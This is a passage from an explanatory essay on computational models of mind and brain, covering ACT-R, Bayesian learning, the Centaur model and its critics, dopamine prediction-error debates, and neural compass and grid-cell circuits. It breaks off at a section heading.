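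Singh showed that a program built to Minsky's plan could run, but nobody compared it with people. In the Web of Stories recording *The Emotion Machine*, Minsky also worried that giving each chapter of the book a plot had wrapped that chapter's useful ideas in "one really large idea that's probably wrong". He had told neuroscientists that an experiment needs two theories, but he never got as far as an experiment on his own theory of the mind.

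### People thinking aloud

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon compared their programs with people. In the late 1950s they and the programmer Cliff Shaw wrote the General Problem Solver, from which Minsky took the idea of an agent that reduces differences. If a parent wants to get a child to nursery school, for example, the difference between the present situation and the goal is distance, which a car can reduce. If the car's battery is dead, getting a new one becomes a goal of its own, and the procedure starts again with that goal.

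Newell and Simon asked students to transform one logical expression into another while thinking aloud, and compared the transcripts with the program's record of its steps. The two often agreed. In one case where they differed, a student applied a rule to both halves of an expression, realised that changing only the left half would have been better, and went back. The program handled the halves one at a time and could not reconsider a step in this way.

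Newell and Simon studied how people solve puzzles such as DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, in which each letter stands for a different digit and D is 5. Two fives make ten, so T is 0 and a 1 carries into the next column. In that column, L + L + 1 ends in R, so R is odd. In the leftmost column, 5 + G makes R, and one student concluded that G must be even. The student then noticed that a 1 might carry over from the column to the right, but decided to forget about that for a minute. A 1 does carry, and G is 1. A program that solved the puzzle without mistakes would be a poor model of this student. Newell and Simon wrote a short list of if-then rules that reproduced most of the student's steps.

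Newell and Simon's rules explain which step a person takes next, unlike recordings of cells that fire for addition. But Newell and Simon wrote the rules after reading a student's transcript, and another student might need different ones.

People's accounts of their own thinking may also be unreliable. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported that shoppers who had to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but denied that position had influenced them. Anders Ericsson and Simon answered that these shoppers were explaining a choice afterwards, whereas people who think aloud only report what is already on their minds. That is a good answer for slow puzzles, but it doesn't help with quick processes such as recognising a word, which nobody can describe as they happen.

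### Predicting how long a memory takes

A cognitive architecture is a fixed set of memories and processes in which researchers can build models of many different tasks. John Anderson, a psychologist at Carnegie Mellon University, developed one of the most successful, ACT-R. It has if-then rules like Newell and Simon's and a separate memory for facts. Each fact i has an activation, which determines how quickly a person can retrieve it:

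A_i = B_i + Σ_j W_j S_ji

B_i depends on how often and how recently the person has used the fact. W_j is the attention the person gives to cue j, and S_ji is the strength of the link between that cue and the fact. The time to retrieve the fact is proportional to e^(−A).

The equation for past use is B_i = ln(Σ_k t_k^(−0.5)), where t_k is the time since the kth use. A single use 100 seconds ago contributes 1/√100, or 0.1. Another use 25 seconds ago would add 0.2, for a total of 0.3. Retrieval time is proportional to e^(−B_i), which is 1 divided by this total, so the second use cuts it to a third.

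The other part of the equation explains an experiment that Anderson published in 1974. Subjects memorised sentences such as "a hippie is in the park" and then had to recognise the ones they had studied. Each person and each place appeared in one, two or three sentences. In ACT-R, a cue that belongs to several facts has a weaker link to each of them: S_ji = S − ln(n), where n is the number of facts. If subjects divide their attention equally between the person, the place and the word "in", each W is 1/3. Retrieval time is then proportional to the cube root of p × q, where p is the number of sentences containing the person and q is the number containing the place.

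Reading the sentence and pressing a button also take time, so the prediction is a constant plus a multiple of that cube root. The first and last rows of the table set the constant at about 0.88 seconds and the multiplier at about 0.23 seconds, and the equation predicts the other rows.

| Sentences with the person and with the place | Predicted time (seconds) | Measured time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
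| 1 and 1 | 1.11 (used to set the constants) | 1.11 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.17 | 1.17 |
| 1 and 3 | 1.21 | 1.19 |
| 2 and 2 | 1.25 | 1.20 |
| 2 and 3 | 1.30 | 1.23 |
| 3 and 3 | 1.36 (used to set the constants) | 1.36 |

The predicted times are never off by more than 0.07 seconds, though they are too long in the middle. People take longer to retrieve each fact about the hippie when they know more about him, which is not obvious beforehand.

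Anderson and Lael Schooler also found a reason why memories should fade as they do. In 1991 they examined two years of *New York Times* headlines and found that the chance of a word appearing on a given day fell with the time since its last appearance, along the same type of curve as human forgetting. If memories fade along this curve, the information a person is most likely to need stays easiest to recall. This is the kind of explanation Marr wanted, and even a biologist who knew everything about CREB would have to study the environment to find it.

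ACT-R has also had practical uses. Anderson's group built computer tutors that follow a student's steps in algebra and compare them with rules for correct and mistaken solutions. In 2014 John Pane and colleagues at the RAND Corporation reported a trial of an algebra course with such a tutor in 147 schools. The course had no benefit in its first year, but in the second it raised an average high-school student by about eight percentile points. It also included new textbooks and lessons, so we can't tell from the trial how much of the gain was due to the theory.

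### Learning from a few examples

ACT-R predicts how fast people remember. Another cognitive model explains how people draw conclusions from little evidence. Suppose a computer has a secret rule about numbers from 1 to 100, and 16 fits it. The rule might be even numbers, square numbers or numbers near 16. If the computer then gives 8, 2 and 64 as further examples, most people are confident that the rule is powers of two. Joshua Tenenbaum explained this in 1999 with Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a belief. The probability of a hypothesis given the evidence is proportional to how plausible the hypothesis was beforehand times how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true.

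If the computer picks its examples at random, a rule that covers m numbers gives each example a probability of 1/m. There are 50 even numbers up to 100, but only six powers of two from 2 to 64. After one example, the evidence favours powers of two by 50/6, or about 8 to 1. After four, it favours them by (50/6)⁴, or about 4,800 to 1, because four even numbers picked at random would rarely all be powers of two.

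But "powers of two except 32" covers five numbers, so the same examples favour it over powers of two by (6/5)⁴, or about 2 to 1. People ignore this rule because it is silly, but a modeller has to build that judgement in by giving the rule a low starting probability. Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis complained in 2012 that Bayesian modellers can adjust such assumptions after seeing the data, so a good fit may mean little.

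In 2015, Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum answered part of this objection with a model that learned its assumptions from examples. The model represents a handwritten character as a small program that draws pen strokes, and it learned from 30 alphabets which strokes are common. In the test, people and the model saw one drawing of a character from an unfamiliar alphabet and had to find another drawing of it among 20 characters. The error rate was 4.5 percent for people, 3.3 percent for the model, and 13.5 percent for a standard deep network of the time.

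This seemed to be good evidence that people think with something like programs. Ten years later, Lake and Thomas Griffiths, another leading author of Bayesian models, were less sure. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025), they point out that networks can also learn quickly if they are trained on many small learning problems. They now think that symbolic and Bayesian models describe the problem people solve (Marr's top level), and that networks may better describe how people solve it.

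Bayesian models have also produced evidence on whether the mind averages conflicting estimates or switches between them. In *Resourcefulness*, Minsky (2005) lists many ways to judge an object's distance, such as its apparent size, its texture, haze, and the difference between the two eyes' images. Each sometimes fails, and he thought people switch quickly between them. According to Singh, Minsky held that when two agents disagree, the mind should look for another point of view instead of averaging.

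In 2002 Marc Ernst and Martin Banks asked people to judge the height of a ridge that they could see and touch. The seen and felt heights secretly differed by a few millimetres. Under Bayes' rule, the best estimate is an average that gives more weight to the more precise sense. If sight indicates 58 millimetres with a typical error of 1, and touch 52 with a typical error of 2, sight gets four times the weight and the best estimate is 56.8. Ernst and Banks calculated the weights in advance from separate measurements of each sense, and people's judgements came close to the prediction. People average the two senses at least when the conflict is small, but with large conflicts they often rely on one, which is closer to Minsky's view.

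### Centaur

Each of these models covers only one task or a few. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues tried to predict behaviour in any psychological experiment that can be described in words. They transcribed into text 160 experiments, which together had more than 60,000 participants and 10 million choices. They then added 0.15 percent more parameters to Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion parameters, and trained only the new ones to predict the participants' choices. They called the resulting model Centaur.

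They held back a tenth of the participants for testing. For each choice, a model assigns a probability p to what the person did. The model's score is the average of −ln p, so lower is better. The last column converts this average into a typical probability.

| Model | Average score | Typical probability of the person's actual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.44 | 64% |
| Existing cognitive models | 0.56 | 57% |
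| Llama without the extra training | 0.58 | 56% |

Centaur did better than the cognitive models in all but one of the experiments where Binz and colleagues compared them. It also did better than them when a familiar task had a new story, with magic carpets instead of spaceships, and when a task offered three options instead of two.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to the cognitive models. Researchers normally fit a cognitive model to each individual, but here each model had one setting for all participants, whereas Centaur's input included everything a participant had done so far in the experiment, which reveals a good deal about their habits.

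A more serious criticism is that a model can predict choices well without behaving like a person. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a game in which one of two slot machines pays more often, until the odds reverse halfway through. If a player picks the first machine 55 times and then the second 45 times, the rule "same as last time" predicts 98 of the last 99 choices. But when the rule plays on its own, it keeps choosing the same machine even after the odds reverse.

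Namazova and colleagues also let Centaur play on its own. In some runs it kept choosing the machine that no longer paid, and plain Llama adapted better. In a game where people explore more when they have more turns left, Centaur did not. It also made far more errors than people on a card-sorting test that was not in its training. Binz and colleagues had run a similar check on the exploration game, where Centaur's average score of 54.1 was close to people's 52.8. So Centaur can earn about as much as a person without matching the pattern of choices that the experimenters designed the game to measure.

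*Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025) reports that on four tasks, Centaur still predicted participants' real choices better than the cognitive models did when the instructions were changed to tell the participant always to choose the letter J. The paper concludes that Centaur relies on statistical patterns without understanding the task. The test is weaker than it looks, because the input also included the participant's earlier choices, which were not all J, and anyone trying to predict the next choice would also ignore the instruction. The result does show how much of Centaur's success can come from patterns in a person's previous answers.

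Science (2025) reported that other critics had found that Centaur could recall far more digits than a human can and gave superhuman reaction times. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) describes it as a step towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mechanism for thinking. That is right about Centaur as an explanation, but the model is still useful for measuring how much of people's behaviour is predictable, and therefore how much a simpler theory is missing.

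Binz and colleagues used Centaur to improve a simpler model of how people choose between two products, each rated good or bad by four experts, some more reliable than others. They asked a language model, DeepSeek-R1, to explain the choices, and it suggested that people count the good ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. On a measure that penalises both bad predictions and extra adjustable numbers, where lower is better, this rule scored 181.7 and Centaur scored 72.5. The choices that only Centaur predicted well were ones where people preferred a product with fewer good ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. A new model that mixed the two strategies, instead of using the expert only for ties, scored 71.7. It was as accurate as Centaur and fits on one line.

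### Searching for readable models

Other researchers have tried to get such models directly from behaviour. Li Ji-An, Marcus Benna and Marcelo Mattar (2025) trained networks with only one to four units to predict the choices of individual people and animals in six reward-based tasks. These networks often did better than standard cognitive models and about as well as much larger networks. A one-unit network's memory is a single number, so the researchers could plot how each outcome changes it. They found that how much an animal learns from an outcome can depend on its current preference, a dependence that standard models had left out.

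A language model can also write the theory as a computer program. *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (2025) describes several such methods. The language model writes a short program that might produce the observed choices, a computer fits it to the data, and the results guide further attempts. Pablo Samuel Castro and colleagues at Google DeepMind used this approach in 2025 on data from people, rats and fruit flies. For each species, it found programs that predicted choices better than the best existing models.

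*Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) notes that GeCCo, one method for producing these short programs, yielded readable models that matched or beat both Centaur and the best models written by hand. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) compares how people and language models play repeated rock-paper-scissors by obtaining a separate model of each. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) applies the approach to reasoning.

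A readable program is easier to test, but it can still be wrong about how a person thinks, because a search through thousands of programs may well find one that predicts the person's choices using different steps from the person's own.

### Different processes, the same behaviour

John Anderson had shown in 1978 how general this problem is. Psychologists were arguing about an experiment by Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler, in which people decided whether two drawings showed the same object from different angles. Each extra 60 degrees between the drawings added about a second to their response time. Some psychologists thought people rotate a picture in their minds, and others thought they change a sentence-like description.

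Suppose the picture theory has three operations. E turns a drawing x into a mental picture, T rotates the picture, and R gives the answer, so the person's response is R(T(E(x))). Now take any translation f that turns each mental picture into its own description, and define a rival theory:

E′ = f E, T′ = f T f⁻¹, R′ = R f⁻¹

The rival theory's response is R f⁻¹ f T f⁻¹ f E(x). Each f⁻¹ f cancels, which leaves R(T(E(x))) again, so the theories predict the same answer for every drawing. If T consists of many small rotations, one can translate each of them in the same way, and if each translated step takes as long as the original, the predicted response times are the same too.

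Zenon Pylyshyn objected that the translated steps might require much more work, so the times need not agree. This is sometimes a good reason to prefer one theory, but it depends on knowing which operations are easy for a brain.

The study of product ratings has the same problem. Binz and colleagues concluded that people combine two strategies rather than add up the experts' weighted ratings. But suppose a person averages the scores from the two strategies equally. The counting strategy gives every expert a weight of 1, and the strategy of relying on the best expert gives weights of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. Their average is also a weighted sum, with weights of 1, 0.75, 0.63 and 0.56. The weighted sum that Binz and colleagues rejected had weights of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. People's choices can show which weights fit better, but not whether a person mixes two strategies or adds up weighted ratings.

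*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues, in discussing Centaur, that researchers who judge a system only by its output can't tell whether it thinks. Griffiths and colleagues recommend comparing models with people on errors, reaction times and spoken explanations as well as accuracy.

Errors in arithmetic can reveal the procedure a child is using. A child who writes 52 − 37 = 25 has probably subtracted the smaller digit from the larger in each column. If so, the child should get 45 for 81 − 46 but the correct answer for 86 − 43. In 1978 John Seely Brown and Richard Burton built a program that diagnosed many faulty procedures of this kind from children's answers. A teacher can then correct the procedure without knowing anything about the child's neurons.

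Response times also help, but they can mislead. In 1966 Saul Sternberg asked people whether a digit was on a short list they had just memorised, and each extra digit on the list added about 38 milliseconds to their response time. He concluded that people check the list one digit at a time. James Townsend later showed that a process that checks all the digits at once, but more slowly for longer lists, can produce the same times. Centaur also accounted for more of the variation in response times than the cognitive models did, using predictions that Binz and colleagues calculated from its uncertainty about each choice, although it has no human-like process that takes longer on hard choices.

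Researchers can limit these alternatives by making one model explain many tasks, as ACT-R does. Changing its memory equation to fit an experiment on sentences also changes its predictions for arithmetic. Researchers can also measure the brain. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur's internal activity was better than a conventional cognitive model's at predicting brain scans of people playing a game. But this is weak evidence that Centaur works like a brain, because a large network has thousands of internal signals to choose from.

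In 2014, Anderson and Jon Fincham used scans to look for changes in the pattern of brain activity while people solved unfamiliar mathematical problems. They found four stages: reading the problem, planning, calculating and responding. Planning took longer when the problem was less familiar, and calculating took longer when there was more arithmetic. Scans can therefore help distinguish between models that predict the same answer and total time but different steps in between. The scans measure blood flow in whole regions over several seconds, so they can help separate planning from calculating but can't show how cells do either.

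## Where theories of behaviour and recordings of neurons have met

Researchers have connected theories of behaviour to single cells in much more detail in two areas, reward learning and the sense of direction. In both, they had a precise theory of one task, which Minsky would have approved of. But the theories did not always come first, and recordings showed that parts of them were wrong.

### Learning from surprises

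If a light regularly comes on before food, a rat learns to expect food when it sees the light. If an experimenter then adds a sound, so that both come before the food, the rat learns almost nothing about the sound. Leon Kamin, who described this effect in the 1960s, called it blocking. The usual explanation is that the light already predicts the food, so there is no surprise to learn from. Minsky's SNARC strengthened whatever had been active shortly before a reward, so it would have given the sound credit too.

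In the 1980s Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto built this idea into a procedure called temporal difference learning. It addresses a difficulty that Minsky had named the credit-assignment problem in 1961. A rat that reaches a dead end may have taken the wrong turn many steps earlier, and it needs some way to find out which turn was to blame. Temporal difference learning corrects predictions at every step instead of waiting for the end:

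δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

V(now) is the total future reward the animal expects in its present situation, and V(next) is what it expects one step later. The reward r arrives between the two. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The prediction error δ is positive if the outcome is better than expected and negative if it is worse.

Suppose a light comes on, a pause follows, and then a monkey gets juice worth 1. Let γ be 0.9. After enough training, V is 1 during the pause and 0.9 during the light. Before the light it is about 0, because the monkey can't tell when the light will come on.

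| Event | r | V(next) | V(now) | δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juice arrives without warning | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The light comes on | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.81 |
| The pause begins | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Juice arrives as predicted | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Juice fails to arrive | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

To learn these values, the animal adds a fraction of δ to V(now) at each step. If the fraction is one half and all values start at 0, the first juice raises the value of the pause to 0.5. On the second trial, the start of the pause therefore produces a positive error, δ = 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, which raises the value of the light to 0.225. On the third trial, the light itself produces a positive error. The prediction has moved back from the juice to the light without the animal having to remember more than one step.

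### The dopamine recordings

Wolfram Schultz had been recording from dopamine cells in monkeys since the 1980s. In one task, a monkey got a drop of juice for touching a lever after a small light came on. At first, most of the cells fired a short burst after the juice. After several days of training, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. If the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the cells fell nearly silent at the moment the juice would have arrived, more than a second after the light.

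This pattern is strange for cells that simply detect juice, but it matches the last column of the table. According to the British Neuroscience Association, Peter Dayan was working at the Salk Institute when he realised that Schultz's cells behaved like an error signal already known in artificial intelligence. Read Montague, who worked on the idea with him, told the Cognitive Neuroscience Society that their first paper on the primate recordings was rejected seven times before it came out in 1996. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) set out the argument the following year.

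Schultz found the pattern before anyone connected it with the theory, but the theory explained why the burst should move and why the cells should pause. It also made new predictions. If one light predicts a second light, which predicts juice, the cells should come to respond only to the first light. If the second light then fails to appear, they should pause when it was due. Later work also compared the size of the responses with the theory. The review *Updating dopamine reward signals* reports that in a task with several steps, in which the chance of reward rose towards the end, monkeys' dopamine responses closely followed the calculated error.

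The signal contains little detail about the reward. Most of the cells responded the same way to a piece of apple and a drop of juice. Schultz and colleagues pointed out that an animal with only this signal might learn to approach food when it was thirsty, so other cells must encode what the reward is.

A match between a signal and an equation doesn't show that the brain learns from the signal. In 2013 Elizabeth Steinberg, Patricia Janak and colleagues tested whether it does, using Kamin's blocking experiment in rats. They used light to make dopamine cells fire just when the fully predicted sugar water arrived, which added an artificial surprise. The rats then learned about the second cue, which they would normally have ignored. Like Newsome's stimulation of MT, this is causal evidence, because changing the cells' activity changed what the rats learned.

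Recordings soon also revealed a mistake in the theory. In the 1997 model, a light starts a kind of clock, and each tick has its own prediction. If juice comes half a second early, the clock still runs to the usual time, and δ should be negative then because no juice arrives. Schultz and Jeffrey Hollerman found that the cells fired a burst when the juice came early but did not pause at the usual time. In 2006 Nathaniel Daw and colleagues changed the model so that the animal infers from the early juice that the wait is over. They kept the equation for the error but changed what "now" and "next" mean in it, and later disputes about dopamine have mostly been about those definitions too.

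### Optimistic and pessimistic cells

In the standard theory, V is a single number, the average reward to expect. Engineers found that some game-playing programs performed at least twice as well if they learned the whole range of possible rewards instead. Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2020), in *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning*, asked whether dopamine cells do this too.

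A small change to the method lets a prediction rise and fall by different fractions of each error. Suppose a reward is 0 or 10 with equal probability. A prediction that rises and falls by the same fraction settles at 5. If the fraction is three times as large for rises as for falls, the prediction settles at 7.5, where a rise of 3 × 2.5 balances a fall of 7.5. If the fraction is three times as large for falls as for rises, it settles at 2.5. A reward of 5 is below the optimistic prediction of 7.5 but above the pessimistic prediction of 2.5. A set of such predictions describes the range of rewards as well as the average.

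Dabney and colleagues examined recordings from mice given one of seven amounts of liquid at random, from 0.1 to 20 microlitres. At 5 microlitres, 13 of 40 cells fired above their normal rate and 10 fired below it, whereas under the standard theory all the cells should switch from firing less to firing more at about the same amount. The differences between cells were consistent across trials and also appeared within a single mouse. Cells that responded more steeply to positive errors than to negative ones tended to switch at larger amounts, as the method requires.

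Neir Eshel, Naoshige Uchida and colleagues had already published these recordings in 2016 and concluded that dopamine neurons share a common response function. The new analysis left out the first fifth of a second, when the cells fire for a reward of any size. This is probably the best example in this field of what Minsky meant by knowing what to look for, because the differences between cells had been in the data for years before a theory from computer science led someone to treat them as more than noise. *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* has since reported a similar spread of predictions among single neurons in monkey cortex.

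### Looking backwards from the reward

Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, proposed that animals instead learn by looking back from an important event to see what came before it. Suppose a mouse hears a tone ten times and gets sugar water after each one, but also gets sugar water ten times without a tone. Looking forwards, the tone predicts sugar water perfectly, but looking backwards, only half of the rewards had a tone before them. In this theory, called ANCCR, dopamine signals that an event is important enough for the animal to learn its cause.

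The two theories usually predict similar dopamine signals, so the team designed eleven tests to separate them. In the simplest, mice that had never been in an experiment got drops of sugar water at random times, on average every 12 seconds. A prediction error should be largest at first and shrink a little as the mice come to expect sugar water there. Instead, the dopamine response grew in every mouse, although the mice had licked eagerly from the first drop. In another test, the team permanently lengthened the delay between a tone and its reward from 3 seconds to 9. The mice soon learned to wait, but their dopamine response to the tone hardly changed, and dopamine did not dip when the old delay ran out. The team also suppressed dopamine cells between the second of two cues and the reward. They calculated that this would prevent learning if dopamine carries the prediction error, but every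 mouse learned.

Jeong and colleagues concluded that dopamine in this part of the brain does not carry the temporal difference error. They acknowledged that they could not rule out every version of the standard theory, because researchers can freely choose what to assume about how an animal divides its experience into situations. They complained that this freedom makes the theory impossible to refute at present. The complaint is fair, because even though Daw's 2006 repair was reasonable, a theory that researchers can repair after every failure does not predict much.

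The reply had the same problem in reverse. The Transmitter's *Does a new theory of dopamine replace the classic model?*, by the head of a laboratory that supports the standard theory, argues that ANCCR also fails a basic test. In 2020 that laboratory had mice move along a virtual track towards a reward and suddenly teleported them forwards or backwards. Dopamine rose briefly after a jump towards the reward and fell after a jump away from it. The term γV(next) − V(now) predicts this, because the expected reward suddenly changes. According to the article, simulations of ANCCR don't reproduce the result, though Jeong's team had claimed they do.

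### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

In *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) gave the two theories a cleaner test. Mice first learned that one odour, A, brought water three times out of four. Some then also got water without any odour, while others got the same amount of extra water, but only after a new odour, C. Odour A came before half of all the rewards in both groups, so a simple calculation working backwards from the reward gives the same result for both. But the mice given unannounced water licked less after odour A, while those given odour C licked as much as before. The dopamine response to odour A fell sharply in the first group and only a little in the second.

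The error equation can explain this through V(now), the value just before odour A. This value is already fairly high when water may come at any moment without warning, so odour A improves on it less. It is lower when an odour always announces the water, because the mouse has to wait for the odour and then for the water. But the 1997 model assigns no value to the time between trials, so it would predict no change. Qian and colleagues tried several ways of representing this time, and the best one assumed that the mouse judges how likely it is that the next trial is about to start.

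Jeong's team could call this another repair, but Qian's team had a fairly good answer. They trained small artificial networks only on the sequence of odours and water, using the same error signal. The networks reproduced the main results and developed a representation similar to the one the researchers had built by hand. A commentary published with the study, *What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025), took the results as support for the standard theory.

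*Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* calls that conclusion premature. If mice treat odours A and C as much the same, then in the group with odour C every reward still follows "an odour", and a backward-looking theory can explain why the mice kept licking. The objection is plausible because Qian's own networks produced nearly identical activity for the two odours. One could test it by first teaching mice to tell A and C apart, for example by pairing them with different rewards.

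The strongest new evidence against the standard theory concerns the speed of learning. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) taught mice that a tone predicts sugar water, with either 60 or 600 seconds between trials. Some of the researchers had also worked on the ANCCR study.

| Time between trials | Trials before mice licked at the tone | Trials before dopamine responded to the tone |
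|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 94 | 36 |
| 600 seconds | 8.8 | 3.6 |

Both groups needed about an hour and a half of training, and mice that got only a tenth as many trials learned just as much in that time. A supporter of the standard theory can set the learning rate ten times higher for the mice with longer waits, but the theory doesn't explain why it should be higher. In ANCCR, the amount an animal learns from each reward depends on how rare rewards are, so the higher rate follows from the theory.

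Uchida's laboratory has looked for the circuit that does the subtraction. Mesa (2026), in *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit*, reports that when the team stimulated one type of cell in the striatum of mice, dopamine cells fired a burst and were inhibited a moment later. If the striatal cells signal expected reward, the burst can stand for V(next) and the delayed inhibition for V(now). The circuit did this even in untrained mice. Vijay Namboodiri, who proposed ANCCR, told Mesa that the finding does not totally rule out his theory, which also compares the present with the recent past.

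The standard equation still describes the moment-to-moment dopamine signal better than its rival, but it can't yet explain how quickly animals learn. It also doesn't specify what makes an animal act on its predictions. Researchers usually treat licking as a measure of expected reward, but Hennig, Burrell and colleagues (2026), in *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning*, argue that dopamine also drives such responses directly. If so, licking is a less reliable guide to what a mouse has learned than many of these experiments assume.

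### A ring that stores a direction

An animal walking in the dark can keep track of which way it is facing by adding up its turns. In 1984 James Ranck reported cells in the rat's brain that fire when the rat's head points in a particular direction, wherever the rat is. Different cells fire for different directions, and they keep working for a while in the dark. In the mid-1990s William Skaggs, Bruce McNaughton and colleagues, and separately Kechen Zhang, proposed how a network of neurons might add up turns to track direction.

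We can picture the cells in a circle, arranged by the direction they prefer. Cells that prefer similar directions excite each other, and the others inhibit each other. Activity then gathers into a single bump, whose position on the circle represents the animal's heading. An invented example has eight cells, one for each main compass direction. Each active cell adds 1 to its own input and to its two neighbours' inputs, and subtracts 1 from every other cell's input. A cell is active at the next step if its total input is above zero. At the start, the cells for north, north-east and east are active, which represents a north-east heading.

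While the animal turns right, a second set of connections also operates. Through it, each active cell adds 2 to its clockwise neighbour and subtracts 2 from its anticlockwise neighbour.

| Cell | Total while the animal stands still | Total while it turns right |
|---|---|---|
| North | 1 | −1 |
| North-east | 3 | 3 |
| East | 1 | 3 |
| South-east | −1 | 1 |
| South | −3 | −3 |
| South-west | −3 | −3 |
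| West | −3 | −3 |
| North-west | −1 | −3 |

When the animal stands still, the same three cells stay active without outside input. When it turns right, the north cell stops firing and the south-east cell starts, so the bump is now centred on east.

This network resembles a flip-flop but stores an angle instead of a bit, and it holds the kind of steady state that Minsky expected of cortical columns. It is less protected against noise, because a flip-flop has only two values to return to, whereas in a ring with smoothly varying activity every angle is equally stable. The network can therefore repair the shape of a damaged bump of activity but can't correct a shift of a few degrees. These errors add up until the sight of a landmark corrects them.

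The ring in this model is a diagram of the connections. In a rat, cells with different preferred directions are mixed together, so no ring is visible in the tissue. It was therefore a surprise when Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman found a visible ring in a fruit fly in 2015. They fixed a fly's head under a microscope and let the fly walk on a floating ball, surrounded by a screen that moved as the fly turned. The fly's cells contained a protein that glows more brightly when the cells are active. In the ellipsoid body, a doughnut-shaped part of the brain, the researchers saw a single bump of activity that moved around as the fly turned. In the dark, the bump still followed the fly's turns, with growing errors, and it stayed in place when the fly stood still.

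Other cells might supply the fly's heading at every moment, so a bump that follows the heading doesn't prove that the ring's cells sustain it themselves. In 2017 Sung Soo Kim, Jayaraman and colleagues used a laser to activate cells at a different point on the ring, which created a new bump. The original bump disappeared, and the new one remained after the laser was off and moved with the fly's turns as usual. The model predicts this if the cells inhibit each other broadly enough to allow only one bump. In the same year Jonathan Green, Gaby Maimon and colleagues described two sets of cells, one for each direction of turning, that do the job of the second set of connections in the example. Stimulating them shifted the bump in the predicted way, and flies needed them to track their heading in the dark.

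The fly also uses the result. Two years later, Green, Maimon and colleagues moved the bump while flies were walking straight. The flies slowed down and turned in the direction that would return the bump to where it had been.

Here, too, findings about cells led theorists to correct the theory. The fly's compass is quite smooth, though it has only a few dozen of these cells. Theorists had assumed that a ring needs many cells to store an angle accurately. With only a few, the bump should tend to settle at certain favoured positions, just as the bump in the example can only move in steps of 45 degrees. In 2024 Marcella Noorman, Ann Hermundstad and colleagues showed mathematically that a very small ring can store any angle if its connections have precisely the right strengths. Small errors in those strengths matter more in a small ring, so the fly's compass depends on a detail that the earlier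 theory could leave out.

### What cells show together

The activity of a single cell in the ring isn't enough to determine the animal's heading. If the north-east cell is firing at half its highest rate, the animal may be facing slightly left or right of north-east, and the activity of the other cells is needed to tell which. Neuroscientists use the term "population code" for information that many cells carry jointly and that can't be read from any one of them.

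In an extreme case, each cell by itself looks completely uninformative. Suppose two cells each fire either 10 or 20 spikes when an animal sees an object on the left or on the right:

| Object | Cell A | Cell B |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 10 | 10 |
| Left | 20 | 20 |
| Right | 10 | 20 |
| Right | 20 | 10 |

If the four cases are equally common, each cell averages 15 spikes whether the object is on the left or the right. A researcher who recorded one cell at a time would conclude that neither cell has anything to do with the object's position. Recording both at once would show that their firing matches for objects on the left and differs for objects on the right. This is the perceptron's two-point problem again, so a receiving cell that only added up its inputs couldn't use the information either.

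Information in real populations is seldom hidden so completely, and most cells show some preference. Kriegeskorte and Douglas also warn that finding information in a population doesn't show that the brain uses it. A computer may be able to work out what an animal saw from the activity in one brain area even if no other area depends on that signal. If a weighted sum is enough to extract the information, other neurons could plausibly extract it in one step, but researchers still have to test whether they do.

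Grid cells show what recording many cells can add. May-Britt Moser, Edvard Moser and their colleagues described these cells, which help rats keep track of where they are, in 2005. Each cell fires at many places, which form a regular pattern of triangles across the floor. Neighbouring cells often have patterns with the same spacing and orientation, but shifted by different amounts. If the rat walks exactly one spacing along the pattern, all of these cells return to the activity they had before. The group's activity therefore wraps around, as in an old video game where a spaceship that leaves one edge of the screen reappears at the opposite edge. Joining the top and bottom of such a screen makes a tube, and joining the tube's ends makes a doughnut.

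Models of grid cells from the 2000s extended the ring to two dimensions and predicted that the cells' activity would form the surface of a doughnut. In 2022 Richard Gardner, the Mosers, Benjamin Dunn and colleagues tested the prediction by recording from hundreds of grid cells in rats at the same time. They treated the cells' activity at each moment as a point with one coordinate per cell, then used a mathematical method that counts the holes in a cloud of points. A ring has one loop, while the surface of a doughnut has two separate loops, one around the tube and one around the central hole, and encloses one hollow space. The recorded activity had both loops and the hollow space.

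The doughnut remained when the rats slept. This finding is more important than the result from walking rats, because any set of cells with matching triangular patterns would produce a doughnut while the rat explores a floor. A sleeping rat isn't moving, so researchers can't plot where a grid cell fires and would find no pattern in a recording from one cell. The cells still kept the same relations to one another. This suggests that connections among the cells create the shape, as the models assume, and that the cells aren't simply responding to what the rat sees and feels.

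### Circuits and populations

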